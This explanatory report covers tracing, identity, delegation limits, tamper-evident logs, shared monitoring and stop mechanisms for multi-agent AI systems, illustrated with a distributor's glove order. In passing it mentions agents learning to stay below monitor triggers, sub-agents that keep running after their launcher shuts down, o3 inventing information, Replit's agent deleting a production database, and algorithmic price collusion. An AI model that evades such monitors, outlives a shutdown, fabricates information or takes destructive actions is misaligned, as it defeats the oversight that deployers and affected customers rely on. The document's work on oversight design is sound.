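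The conventions still have the status "Development" in November 2026, as Acharya (2026) notes in *The Two-Ledger Model*, so field names may change. Existing tools are supposed to keep sending the old format until someone switches them over. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for only the new name will miss records from vendors that still use the old one.

By default, tools don't record the content of messages, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). They can instead put the content in the span, where anyone with access to the trace can read it, or in separate storage, with only a reference in the span. Greptime sells a telemetry database, but its preference for separate storage in production makes sense because the content can then have its own access rules and deletion date.

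With the default settings, the trace might show that the purchasing agent called a model twice, used 1,500 tokens and finished without an error, but it would not include content such as the word "Wednesday". The distributor should therefore require vendors A and B to record content at least for steps that commit the company to something.

A trace can also show which rule stopped an agent. Kubernetes is an open-source project for running software across many machines. Its proposal *Observability in Agentic Networking* describes an agent that tries to delete a customer's data. The gateway refuses, and the trace records that no rule allowed the action. For retries, the proposal suggests keeping the same trace number and storing a fingerprint of each prompt instead of its full text.

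### Where a trace breaks

Every program along the way must pass the header on. Suppose an order involves five handoffs, and each one preserves the header 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a complete trace is

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

so about 41% of orders have at least one break. To get complete traces for 95% of orders, each handoff would have to succeed about 99% of the time. In practice failures are often not independent. If vendor B's software never forwards the header, every trace that goes through it breaks at the same place, which at least makes the fault easy to find.

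Random sampling also breaks traces, as it would for the glove order's four vendors. Even if three vendors each keep a random 10% of traces, all three keep their parts of a given trace just 0.1% of the time. At least one vendor keeps its part in 27% of cases, so only about one in 270 stored traces is complete.

A shared rule lets the vendors keep the same traces without exchanging extra messages. W3C recommends random trace numbers partly so that tools can use the number to decide whether to keep a trace. If all three vendors keep every trace whose number ends in 0, they will all keep the same traces, about one in sixteen. The first agent can also use the header's final digits to signal that it is keeping a trace, but W3C treats this signal as a recommendation because a caller may have a bug or be trying to overload the recipient with data. For purchases, the distributor should require its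 vendors to keep every trace.

The boundary with the supplier is harder to fix by contract. W3C lets a company start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, though it asks companies to do so as little as possible. The standard bans personal information from the header, but if the purchasing agent asks for 250 cartons and then for 150 under the same trace number, the supplier can still tell that both requests belong to one job. If the supplier starts a new trace, C1 no longer has a parent, and the distributor's tree ends at B2.

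Records can also be joined by business keys, such as order numbers. Acharya proposes trying the trace number first, then identifiers from A2A or MCP messages, then business keys, and finally a statistical match. Each link is stored with the method used and a confidence level. In a simulation with synthetic data, this assigned more than 99% of AI costs to a transaction even when no trace numbers got through. The aim was to find out what each order cost. An order number can show that a booking belongs to the clinics' order without showing which step led to it, so an investigator would still want the tree.

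### Naming the agent and whoever it acts for

A trace number doesn't prove identity, because anyone who sees it can copy it. The Kubernetes proposal would send identifiers for the agent and its user alongside the trace. These help with searching, but a dishonest program could fill in someone else's identifiers, so the supplier needs a way to check who is making a request.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent exactly one unique identifier and a credential tied to it by a cryptographic key. The agent proves that it holds the key without revealing it. Credentials should expire quickly, and the language model should never have access to them, since a malicious message could cause the model to reveal them. When an agent acts for someone else, the audit trail should record that too. The proposal is a draft for the Internet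 Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and one of the IETF's working groups has since adopted it.

When agents share an account, a system's record can't show which of them acted. If the order agent, the purchasing agent and the supervisor all use the stock system through an account called "warehouse", and one of them reserves 100 cartons by mistake, the stock system records only that "warehouse" did it. The vendors' traces might narrow down which one it was, but the stock system's record cannot. Kasselman and colleagues likewise object to long-lived API keys, fixed codes that programs use to log in, because they "do not convey identity". Anyone who copies such a key can also use it, as the thieves did with Drift's tokens. If a credential is tied to a cryptographic key, a thief who copies the credential needs that key as well.

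An agent's record should also show who gave it authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest a method that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used system for logging in to websites. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The distributor's purchasing manager logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users, and receives a token that identifies the manager.
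2. The manager registers the purchasing agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can also describe its version and known limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the manager has withdrawn it. It can also give an address for logs.
4. The purchasing agent presents the tokens to the supplier's system, which verifies them before agreeing to a sale.

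The limits on the agent have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. A manager might write "restock gloves, but don't spend too much". South and colleagues consider such instructions too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They propose having a language model turn the instruction into exact rules, such as a list of suppliers and a maximum price, for the manager to review.

Showing the whole delegation token to the supplier would reveal the highest price the distributor will pay. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, which let the holder disclose only some of the claims in a signed document. The purchasing agent could prove that it may buy gloves without disclosing its price limit. The supplier then couldn't check the limit, so the distributor's own payment system would have to enforce it.

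### Passing on less authority at each step

An agent that delegates part of its work should pass on only the authority that part requires. OAuth can already record a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B to C, according to a draft on delegation chains submitted to the IETF (2026). Several newer drafts would also let the recipient check that no agent in the chain has passed on more authority than it had. Here is an example with a mistake in the last row:

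| Who delegates to whom | Permitted action | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager to purchasing agent | Buy and ship medical supplies | $20,000 | Friday, 18:00 |
| Purchasing agent to freight agent | Ship the gloves | $500 | Monday, 18:00 |
| Freight agent to courier's agent | Collect the gloves | $800 | Monday, 17:00 |

The courier's system should reject this chain because the freight agent delegated $800 but had only $500 to pass on. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires the recipient to check every link. If it checked only the last one, the courier's agent could delegate $700 to a driver's agent, and that link would look valid because $700 is less than $800. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes a check that works offline, so a warehouse could still verify a chain if its connection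 to the identity provider failed.

Software can easily compare amounts and dates, but it needs a shared vocabulary to compare permissions. For example, the courier's system has to treat "collect" as part of "ship".

These checks do not cap total spending, since the purchasing agent could delegate its full $20,000 limit to each of five other agents, which could then spend $100,000 between them. Acharya describes one draft in which tokens set a spending ceiling for each delegation chain but, by design, do not keep a running balance, so the distributor would still need a shared counter.

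Short expiry times help when a limit changes, as in Reid and colleagues' case of the buyer who lowered a spending limit during a negotiation. If the agent's tokens had expired after fifteen minutes, the agent would have had to fetch a new one with the lower limit before closing the deal.

None of this is a finished standard. According to a draft on credential delegation submitted to the IETF (2026), several dozen individual proposals deal with some part of agent identity or delegation, but no standard defines a portable, unchangeable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, when and through which delegation chain. A distributor that signs contracts now should expect to replace whatever its vendors offer.

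### Detecting altered records

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes but cannot prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

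Take four records from the glove order, and write H for the hash function:

| Record | Hash chain | Merkle tree, bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the order agent promises 600 cartons for Thursday | C1 = H(R1) | L1 = H(R1) |
| R2: the purchasing agent asks for 250 cartons | C2 = H(C1, R2) | L2 = H(R2) |
| R3: the sales agent offers Wednesday | C3 = H(C2, R3) | L3 = H(R3) |
| R4: the purchasing agent accepts | C4 = H(C3, R4) | L4 = H(R4) |

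In a hash chain, each fingerprint includes the one before it. If somebody changes "Wednesday" to "Friday" in R3, C3 and C4 both change. Anyone who kept the original C4 can recalculate the chain and see that it no longer matches.

A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints in pairs:

> L12 = H(L1, L2), L34 = H(L3, L4), root = H(L12, L34)

Changing any record changes the root. The tree also lets someone prove that one record belongs to the log without showing the others. To prove that R3 belongs, the distributor hands over R3, L4 and L12. The supplier calculates L3 from R3, combines it with L4 to get L34, and combines that with L12 to get the root. The supplier never sees what the distributor promised the clinics. The same proof for a log of a million records would need about 20 fingerprints.

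Short records need extra protection, because someone who has only L3 could try every likely offer until one gives the right fingerprint. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this. Companies must also agree on the exact format, since one extra space changes the fingerprint.

If vendor B holds all the records and the only copy of the root, it can alter a record and recalculate everything above it, so another party must also hold a copy of the root. Vendor B could sign its latest root and send it to the distributor every hour. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check, so vendor B could not later deny having sent that root. It could still alter a record during the hour before the root goes out.

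### A test on A2A messages

*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) combines a Merkle tree with a list of the evidence a given kind of case should contain. In its insurance claim example, a human doctor opens a case, one agent orders a laboratory test, a second produces the result and a third submits the claim. The system fingerprints the preserved A2A messages, these four events and the three links between them, and builds the tree from the events and links. A checking program later compares everything with a trusted copy of the root, without contacting any of the agents.

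The program then checks whether the evidence supports the claim. All four events must be there and belong to the same case, and each must link to the one it depends on and come after it. The researchers tested one valid set of evidence and 13 altered ones:

| Alteration | Sets | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's opening of the case, the test order, the result or a required receipt was missing | 4 | List of required evidence |
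| An event belonged to another case | 1 | Case number |
| Events were in the wrong order, or a link led nowhere | 2 | Rules on order and links |
| Someone changed an event's case number, content fingerprint or position after its fingerprint was taken | 3 | Event's fingerprint |
| Someone changed a link or a preserved message | 2 | Fingerprint of the link or message |
| The laboratory result disappeared after someone recorded the root | 1 | Root |

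The program accepted the valid set and rejected all 13 others, and its reasons for each rejection included the expected one. It also accepted a second valid set, which the researchers made with the official A2A toolkit for Python. In the most useful case, the laboratory result was missing before anyone calculated the root. Every fingerprint was correct, so a check for tampering alone would have accepted the set.

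The tests were very narrow. The researchers designed the alterations themselves, used invented evidence for one healthcare process and did not test cases with several competing chains of events. Rejecting 13 known alterations shows that the checks work as intended, but it does not show how often they would catch real mistakes or fraud. The program also assumes that the evidence was captured honestly, that the root is genuine and that the checking rules are sound, and it does not verify who the agents are.

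The distributor could use the list of required evidence to check that each purchase has the order agent's promise, the supplier's offer, the acceptance and a carrier's booking with an arrival date. Monday's records would fail this check because they lack the booking, even though no one tampered with them. Alshammari and Bahsi designed their program for disputes after the event, but checking the links, order and required evidence for a chain of 100 events typically took under a millisecond. The distributor could run a similar check before the two o'clock deadline for cancelling.

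### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key committed to a record, not that the record is true. The supplier's agent could sign "250 cartons, Wednesday" and the purchasing agent could sign its acceptance, and both signatures would be valid even if the gloves were still on the road on Thursday. But the signatures would settle an argument over what the agents had written to each other.

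A signature does not show that a log is complete. Vendor B could leave out an embarrassing step and sign the rest. Numbering the records exposes a deletion from the middle, but not a step that the software never recorded. The best check is another party's copy. If the sales agent's log contains an offer that is missing from the purchasing agent's, somebody has to explain the difference. The supplier and the distributor have opposing interests in a dispute, so they are unlikely to leave out the same message on purpose.

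This favours a federated audit record, in which each company keeps its own log and all agree on how to link and check the entries. Vendors A, B and D could each send the distributor a signed root of its log every hour, along with an index of trace numbers, agents and times. When the supervisor asks about the glove order, each vendor would return its records with the fingerprints needed to check them against the root. If a vendor had deleted a record, the index would still show that the record had existed. The supplier could take part while releasing only records of its dealings with the distributor.

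A central database would be faster to search and would still work if a vendor went out of business or refused to answer. But it would raise the same privacy objections as the Consolidated Audit Trail. Federation suits a group of companies with no common regulator, provided the contracts set a deadline for vendors to answer.

### Storage, confidentiality and vendors' interests

Storage is probably the smallest cost. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the whole chat history that the model receives, so a long task stores the same text repeatedly. If an agent calls its model 20 times and each call adds 3,000 tokens, the stored inputs total

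> 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630,000 tokens

although only 60,000 of them are new. At about four characters per token, that is 2.5 megabytes per task. A thousand such tasks a day would fill just under a terabyte a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its fingerprint would cut this by about 90%. Monitoring services can charge far more than the price of a disk, however, and a large marketplace would have many times the distributor's volume.

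Loss of confidentiality is a more serious drawback, because joined records reveal things that no single record does. Vendor A's log shows what a clinic paid, and vendor B's shows what the distributor paid for the same gloves. Anyone who can read the joined trace can calculate the distributor's profit on them. Storing message content separately limits this, since the supervisor can then follow the steps of an order without seeing the prices.

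Vendors have an interest in what the trail shows. If the clinics' claim depends on whether the purchasing agent misread a date, vendor B is supplying evidence that could be used against its own product. Hashing stops vendor B from quietly changing its records later, but vendor B still decides which steps its software records. The distributor can specify the required records in the contract and compare them with its own gateway's copy of the messages. It cannot make that comparison for steps inside the agent, where vendor B's log may be the only source.

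For the glove order, links between records would help most and are the easiest to add. The supervisor needed to get from the clinics' order to the carrier's arrival date in minutes. Nobody forged a record on Monday, and the agents' identities were not in doubt. Signed roots become useful when companies dispute who should pay, but the distributor has to arrange them in advance, because a root recorded after the dispute begins cannot show what the log contained before.

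## Shared monitoring and the power to stop agents

Even a complete, signed trail of the distributor's glove order would not reveal the shortage that arises when five distributors each order slightly more than usual from one supplier. Detecting it requires adding up all five orders, which population-level monitoring does. This monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can act on the alarm in time.

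### Watching the combined behaviour of many agents

Reid and colleagues describe population-level monitoring as shared infrastructure that combines data from several organisations to find patterns none of them can see alone. Participants could send a few figures at agreed intervals:

| What participants send | How the monitor combines it | What triggers an alert | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
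| Cartons ordered, by delivery day | Total | The total exceeds the supplier's capacity | Supplier |
| Price changes and their times | Comparison across sellers | Prices keep moving together although costs have not changed | Marketplace operator |
| Requests to a shared service | Total per minute | The total approaches the service's limit | The service's operator |
| Which agents dealt with each other | Graph of connections | A few agents handle a growing share of the dealings | Marketplace operator |

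A total can also reveal a fault too small for any one company to notice. Suppose five distributors each have about 20 late deliveries a week from the same supplier, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 3. One week each has 25, because the supplier's new sales agent quotes dispatch dates that buyers' agents read as arrival dates. For a single distributor, that is 1.7 standard deviations above average, which happens by chance about one week in twenty. If the five normally vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is

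> 3 × √5 ≈ 6.7

The total of 125 is then 3.7 standard deviations above its average of 100, and chance alone would produce a total that high about once in 10,000 weeks. But a snowstorm could also delay all five distributors' deliveries at once, so somebody still has to find out why the total rose.

Reid and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for automatic responses secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But if the system slows down a company's orders, the company then can't check whether the monitor followed its rules. An outside auditor should therefore know the triggers.

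### Adding up orders without revealing them

Companies can calculate a total without showing one another their figures. Suppose vendors B, E and F run purchasing agents for different distributors, whose planned orders come to 450, 380 and 330 cartons. The supplier can deliver 1,000. The vendors can use a cryptographic technique called secure summation:

1. Each vendor splits its figure into three numbers. It picks two at random between 0 and 9,999 and chooses the third so that the sum ends in its figure. Only the last four digits count, so 10,450 stands for 450.
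2. It keeps one number and sends one privately to each of the other vendors.
3. Each vendor adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the last four digits.
4. Anyone can add the three announcements to get the total.

| | Held by B | Held by E | Held by F | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's figure, split | 7,212 | 1,905 | 1,333 | 0450 |
| E's figure, split | 2,648 | 5,071 | 2,661 | 0380 |
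| F's figure, split | 9,034 | 806 | 490 | 0330 |
| Announced | 8,894 | 7,782 | 4,484 | 1160 |

The planned orders exceed the supplier's capacity by 160 cartons. Vendor E has seen only a random-looking number from each of the others. It can subtract its own 380 from the total and learn that B and F plan to order 780 between them, but not how much each plans to order. With only two participants, this subtraction would reveal the other's exact figure. Two vendors who share their figures can also work out the third's. If vendor B leaves the scheme and the next total is 710, the others can guess that B had 450.

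The method does not catch lies. If vendor B enters 200 instead of 450, the total is 910 and no alarm sounds. The secrecy that protects honest vendors also hides the false figure. The total leaves out orders that a clinic phones in directly to the supplier, and it counts an order twice if a distributor gives it to two vendors' agents as a precaution. It would also miss the original fault in the glove order, because it counts the 250 cartons the same way whichever day they arrive.

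The shared total gives a warning before any distributor has promised the gloves to a clinic. Without it, the supplier could still add up the orders itself, but only once they came in, and a well-built sales agent would then refuse the excess.

Somebody also has to decide who gets less. If the supplier cut every order to about 86% of its size (1,000/1,160), the three vendors' customers would get 388, 328 and 284 cartons. But buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this habit in 1997 as one cause of wild swings in supply chains. Purchasing agents that received the alarm might react the same way within seconds. The supplier should receive the alarm before they do, and base each buyer's share on the orders planned before the alarm.

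### Where to put the monitor

A deployer can monitor its own agents through a control plane, software that lists agents from different vendors and applies the deployer's rules to them. Dunlap, in *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, names IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, Salesforce's Agent Fabric, ServiceNow's AI Control Tower and Boomi's Enterprise Platform as examples. IBM's product covers IBM's own agents and others that use A2A, and Boomi has bought a gateway company, Lunar.dev, to control access to MCP servers. Microsoft and Oracle instead build governance into their own platforms, although Microsoft says its tools also cover agents built by partners. Dunlap compares the companies' strategies but does not test how well the products work.

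Two other designs involve more than one deployer. In the first, a shared body, such as a marketplace operator or an industry association, would collect figures from everyone who takes part. In the second, companies would tell one another about incidents directly.

| Design | Reach | Cost | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane or gateway | The deployer's own agents and the messages they exchange with others | Software, integration and computing power | Agents bypass it; it cannot see other buyers' orders |
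| Shared body | All participants' combined behaviour | Common infrastructure, staff and agreement on rules | Companies stay out, send false figures or appear under several names |
| Incident reports only | Anyone who receives the reports | Mostly staff time | Reports arrive after the harm, or never |

Control planes often use the same messaging standards, but Dunlap notes that the products remain proprietary. A distributor that writes its stop rules in one vendor's control plane may have to rewrite them if it changes vendor. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned about, according to TechSpot. The article cites estimates that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. At that rate, a distributor that spends $10,000 a month on running its agents would pay another $2,000. Adding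 up order totals takes far less computing power than having one model check another's work.

A shared body has to know who its participants are. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A monitor that counted each agent as an independent buyer could mistake one company's activity for a trend across the market. A platform can expel a harmful agent, as AI Village eventually did with o3 after it had invented information for months, but the ban covers only that platform.

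Exchanging incident reports is the easiest design to start with. Reid and colleagues would require it of companies that share an environment, because a fault that passes through several of them may cause visible harm in only one. Public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, record harm only once it becomes public, so they favour dramatic cases, such as Replit's coding agent deleting a live production database. A misread delivery date would probably never appear there, although every other customer of the same supplier would benefit from knowing about it.

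The distributor could sensibly start with a control plane for its own agents and a contract that requires its vendors and the supplier to report incidents. A shared body makes more sense for a marketplace, where an operator already handles everyone's orders.

### Giving several agents the chance to prevent harm

Designers can divide decisions so that more than one agent is always able to prevent harm, instead of adding an outside monitor. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, call this property peer k-oversight. They represent a process as a map of decision points, each controlled by at most one agent, and mark some end points as harmful. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided all harm whatever the others did. A process has peer k-oversight if at least k agents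 are responsible on every route to harm.

Their example has three lakes and six factories. The factories take turns to dump one load of pollutant each, and each can choose between two lakes. Four factories border each lake, and its fish die only if all four choose it. Three AI agents make the decisions: Red for factories 1 and 4, Amber for 2 and 5, and Green for 3 and 6. Only two of the first three factories border any given lake, and the same is true of the last three. After the first three loads, there are two possibilities:

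- Each lake has one load. No lake can receive more than two more, so all the fish survive.
- One lake has two loads, and only its fish are in danger. Two of the remaining factories border that lake, and different agents control them. Either agent can save the fish by choosing the other lake.

Two agents are therefore responsible whenever fish die, which makes this two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents can achieve it too. Here, one agent could control factories 1 to 3 and the other could control factories 4 to 6. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

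The result assumes that agents act one at a time, can see what has happened so far and know which outcomes are harmful. The distributors' glove orders don't meet these assumptions, because each company orders without seeing the others' figures. No distributor can choose an order size that guarantees enough gloves for everyone whatever the others order, so by this definition nobody is responsible for the shortage. The misread "Wednesday" doesn't meet them either, because neither agent could tell that its next step would lead to harm.

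An agent that is responsible in this sense could have prevented the harm, but it would not necessarily have noticed the danger. If two agents each miss one danger in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. The second agent helps less if both use the same model and so tend to miss the same dangers.

The distributor can still use the idea for its own purchases by letting both the purchasing agent and a separate ordering program refuse any purchase that lacks a confirmed arrival date. Companies have long applied a similar rule, called separation of duty, to people. For example, one employee approves a payment and another makes it.

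### A stop order for the gloves

If the supervisor realises at one o'clock on Monday that the gloves will arrive late, they can pause the distributor's own agents but not the supplier's sales agent. Shutting down the purchasing agent immediately could make matters worse, because that agent would normally send the cancellation. The supervisor should first block it from making new purchases but leave it able to cancel existing ones.

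A2A has a command for cancelling a task, which is different from cancelling an order. Under the specification, the server should try to cancel a running task but may not succeed, and it returns an error if the task has already finished. The sales agent marked the glove task "completed" a few minutes after ten, so at one o'clock the purchasing agent has to open a new task asking the supplier to cancel the order. Whether the order can still be cancelled depends on the supplier's terms. If the supervisor had intervened while the sales agent was still waiting for confirmation, cancelling the task might have been enough.

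Suppose the purchasing agent has also engaged a freight agent, which has engaged a courier's agent. Stopping the purchasing agent doesn't automatically stop the other two. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unseen after the agent that launched them has shut down. They recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent passes its own stop order to every agent it started. This requires each agent to keep a list of its sub-agents, and each should report back once they have stopped. A2A does not require a server to tell the client which agents the server has engaged, so the supervisor may not know that the list is incomplete.

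A stop message can also get lost, so Reid and colleagues suggest two safeguards that work without one. Agents can shut down automatically after a set time, and the platform can limit how many run at once and how many resources they use. The courier's agent belongs to another company, so the distributor can only ask that company to stop it.

### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

An agent may keep acting after its deployer withdraws its permission, if nobody checks the permission again. Suppose the agent holds a token that is valid for 60 minutes, and it acts ten times a minute. If the deployer withdraws permission just after issuing the token, the agent can still take

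> 10 × 60 = 600 actions

before the token expires. More frequent checks reduce this number:

| Authority checked | Most actions after withdrawal | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60 minutes | 600 | 1 |
| Every 15 minutes | 150 | 4 |
| Every 5 minutes | 50 | 12 |
| Before every action | Only an action already under way | 600 |

If withdrawals come at random moments, the average is half the maximum. But if the agent has five sub-agents that work at the same speed, each with its own new 60-minute token, they could take another 3,000 actions in total.

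Checking permission before every action adds delay and stops the agent whenever the permission system is down. A reasonable compromise is to check only before actions that commit the company, such as purchases. If the agent takes 600 actions an hour and one in twenty is a purchase, that requires 30 checks an hour.

The timing of the check can matter more than the number of actions. In a case from Reid and colleagues, a spending limit was cut from $20,000 to $10,000 while an agent was negotiating. The agent needed only one action, closing the deal, to exceed the new limit. After that, the buyer's practical recourse was the marketplace's dispute process.

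A check just before closing would have prevented the purchase. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period during which either side can withdraw. This slows trade, since the seller may hold the goods until the period ends. For gloves ordered on Monday and needed on Thursday, a one-hour period would do little harm, but a 24-hour one would take a third of the available time.

### A 35-second halt inside one company

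OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache, a stored copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate.

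At ten actions a minute, an agent could take about six actions in 35 seconds, compared with 600 in the token example. OpenAI can do this because it runs the models, the jobs and the permission system. An agent built on a language model cannot plan its next step without calling the model, so whoever runs the model can stop the agent. In the glove order, that is vendor B or the developer of its model, and the distributor needs a contract that specifies how quickly they will do so.

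The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. At the distributor, three hours pass before the supervisor suspects anything, so a faster switch would save little time. Cutting off the model also doesn't recall messages an agent has already sent. OpenAI does not rely on the halt alone, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment, and safeguards that block misuse.

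If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until service returns, which engineers call failing closed. This suits research jobs, which can usually wait. A distributor that did the same would stop taking clinics' orders whenever its monitor crashed. The distributor could instead hold new purchases, let agents keep filling small orders from stock, and have robots put down their loads before stopping.

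No comparable switch covers several companies. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared marketplaces, identity providers and model registries. No standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

### Undoing actions and starting again

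A stop prevents further actions, but somebody still has to deal with earlier ones. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed giving each step of a long transaction a compensating action, a second step that makes up for the first. For the gloves, the supervisor has these options:

| What the agents did | Compensating action | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved a loading bay | Release it | Any time before the lorry arrives |
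| Bought 250 cartons | Ask the supplier to cancel | Two o'clock |
| Promised 600 cartons for Thursday | Agree a part delivery or a new date | Depends on the clinics |
| Told the supplier how many cartons the distributor needed | None | Already irreversible |

If the supervisor cancels the purchase before another wholesaler has confirmed a replacement, the distributor could end up with neither. It is safer to secure the replacement, then cancel the original purchase, and then update the bay. The supervisor would contact the clinics only if no wholesaler could deliver in time.

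Restarting agents after a pause carries its own risk. In a write-up of a service disruption, OpenAI says a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that allocates computing capacity to its models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, the queued changes all ran at once and temporarily took several model servers out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

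A paused purchasing agent could fail the same way. If the order agent keeps reporting shortfalls to it for an hour, the purchasing agent may buy everything in the queue when it restarts, including gloves that the supervisor has meanwhile ordered elsewhere. The distributor should make the agent compare each queued request with current stock and orders, and release the requests gradually.

### Whether shared monitoring creates new dangers

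An organisation that can watch and stop many companies' agents has considerable power over those companies. A marketplace that also sells its own goods could slow down a rival's agents and call it a safety measure. This risk is smaller if the monitoring organisation can only send alarms and briefly slow new orders, while each company keeps the power to stop its own agents. Participants would also need a record of every intervention and a way to appeal. This arrangement responds more slowly, so it suits a shortage that builds up over days better than a market that collapses in minutes.

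With secure summation, such a body holds no individual orders to steal, which makes it a less attractive target. An attacker could still use the stop command to halt every participant at once. Requiring two organisations to approve a general halt would make that harder. But if the system fails closed, an attacker can stop everyone just by disabling the monitor. This is a further reason to let low-risk work continue when the monitor fails.

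The objection about competition is harder to answer, because companies that share figures to prevent a shortage might use them to coordinate prices or divide customers. Sellers' software can already coordinate without a shared monitor. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit channel for communicating. A monitor that compares price changes across sellers is one of the few ways to detect such coordination, provided an independent operator runs it and the sellers do not see the results.

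Totals can still reveal too much when there are few participants. Guidelines that US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023 treated some information exchanges as safe if a third party ran them, at least five companies took part and the data were more than three months old. Data that old would not help with an order of gloves due on Thursday. A scheme for current orders would have to rely on other protections, such as leaving out prices, admitting enough participants and telling buyers only whether the total is too high.

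## Who must oversee, and who must supply the information

Only a law or a contract can oblige the vendors in the glove order to share their logs or join a monitoring scheme. The European Union's AI Act sets oversight duties mainly for uses it classes as high-risk, and ordering gloves is not one of them. Warehouse robots mostly count as machinery, and since July 2026 AI in machinery has fallen almost entirely under separate rules. Software that filters job applications or ranks candidates is high-risk, however, so the Act's oversight articles would cover a distributor that used agents to recruit its warehouse staff.

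### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act's "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which is usually the vendor. Five articles divide the work of oversight:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events, including those a deployer needs for monitoring |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that cover the system's abilities, limits, planned changes and oversight measures, and how to collect and read its logs |
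| 14 | Provider, and deployer for measures the provider leaves to it | A person can understand, monitor, override and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep logs |

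VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes Article 14 as giving providers design and information duties and giving deployers operational duties. This split is sensible for one product from one vendor, because only the vendor can build the log and the stop button, and only the deployer knows how its staff use them.

These articles were due to apply to hiring systems in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A distributor that buys hiring agents in 2027 may therefore have to rely on its contracts for years.

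### Three agents and one rejected applicant

Suppose 400 people apply for warehouse jobs. Vendor K's agent summarises each CV, vendor L's agent ranks the summaries, and vendor M's agent invites the top 20 to an interview and rejects everyone else. One applicant drove forklifts for nine years and then took two years of parental leave. Vendor K designed its summaries to list jobs, so the leave appears as "no employment". Vendor L's agent weights recent experience heavily, as its instructions explain, and puts the applicant in 230th place. The hiring manager reads the top 20 and finds nothing wrong.

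If vendor L sells all three agents as one product under its own name, it is the provider of the whole system and must agree in writing with vendors K and M on what they will supply. The July amendment extended these agreements to AI models and introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not.

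The distributor is in a worse position if it buys the agents separately and connects them. It gets three sets of instructions, and nobody has to write one for the combination. The agreements under Article 25 are between providers and their suppliers, so they don't include deployers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds that an orchestrator with three sub-agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether vendors market the sub-agents independently.

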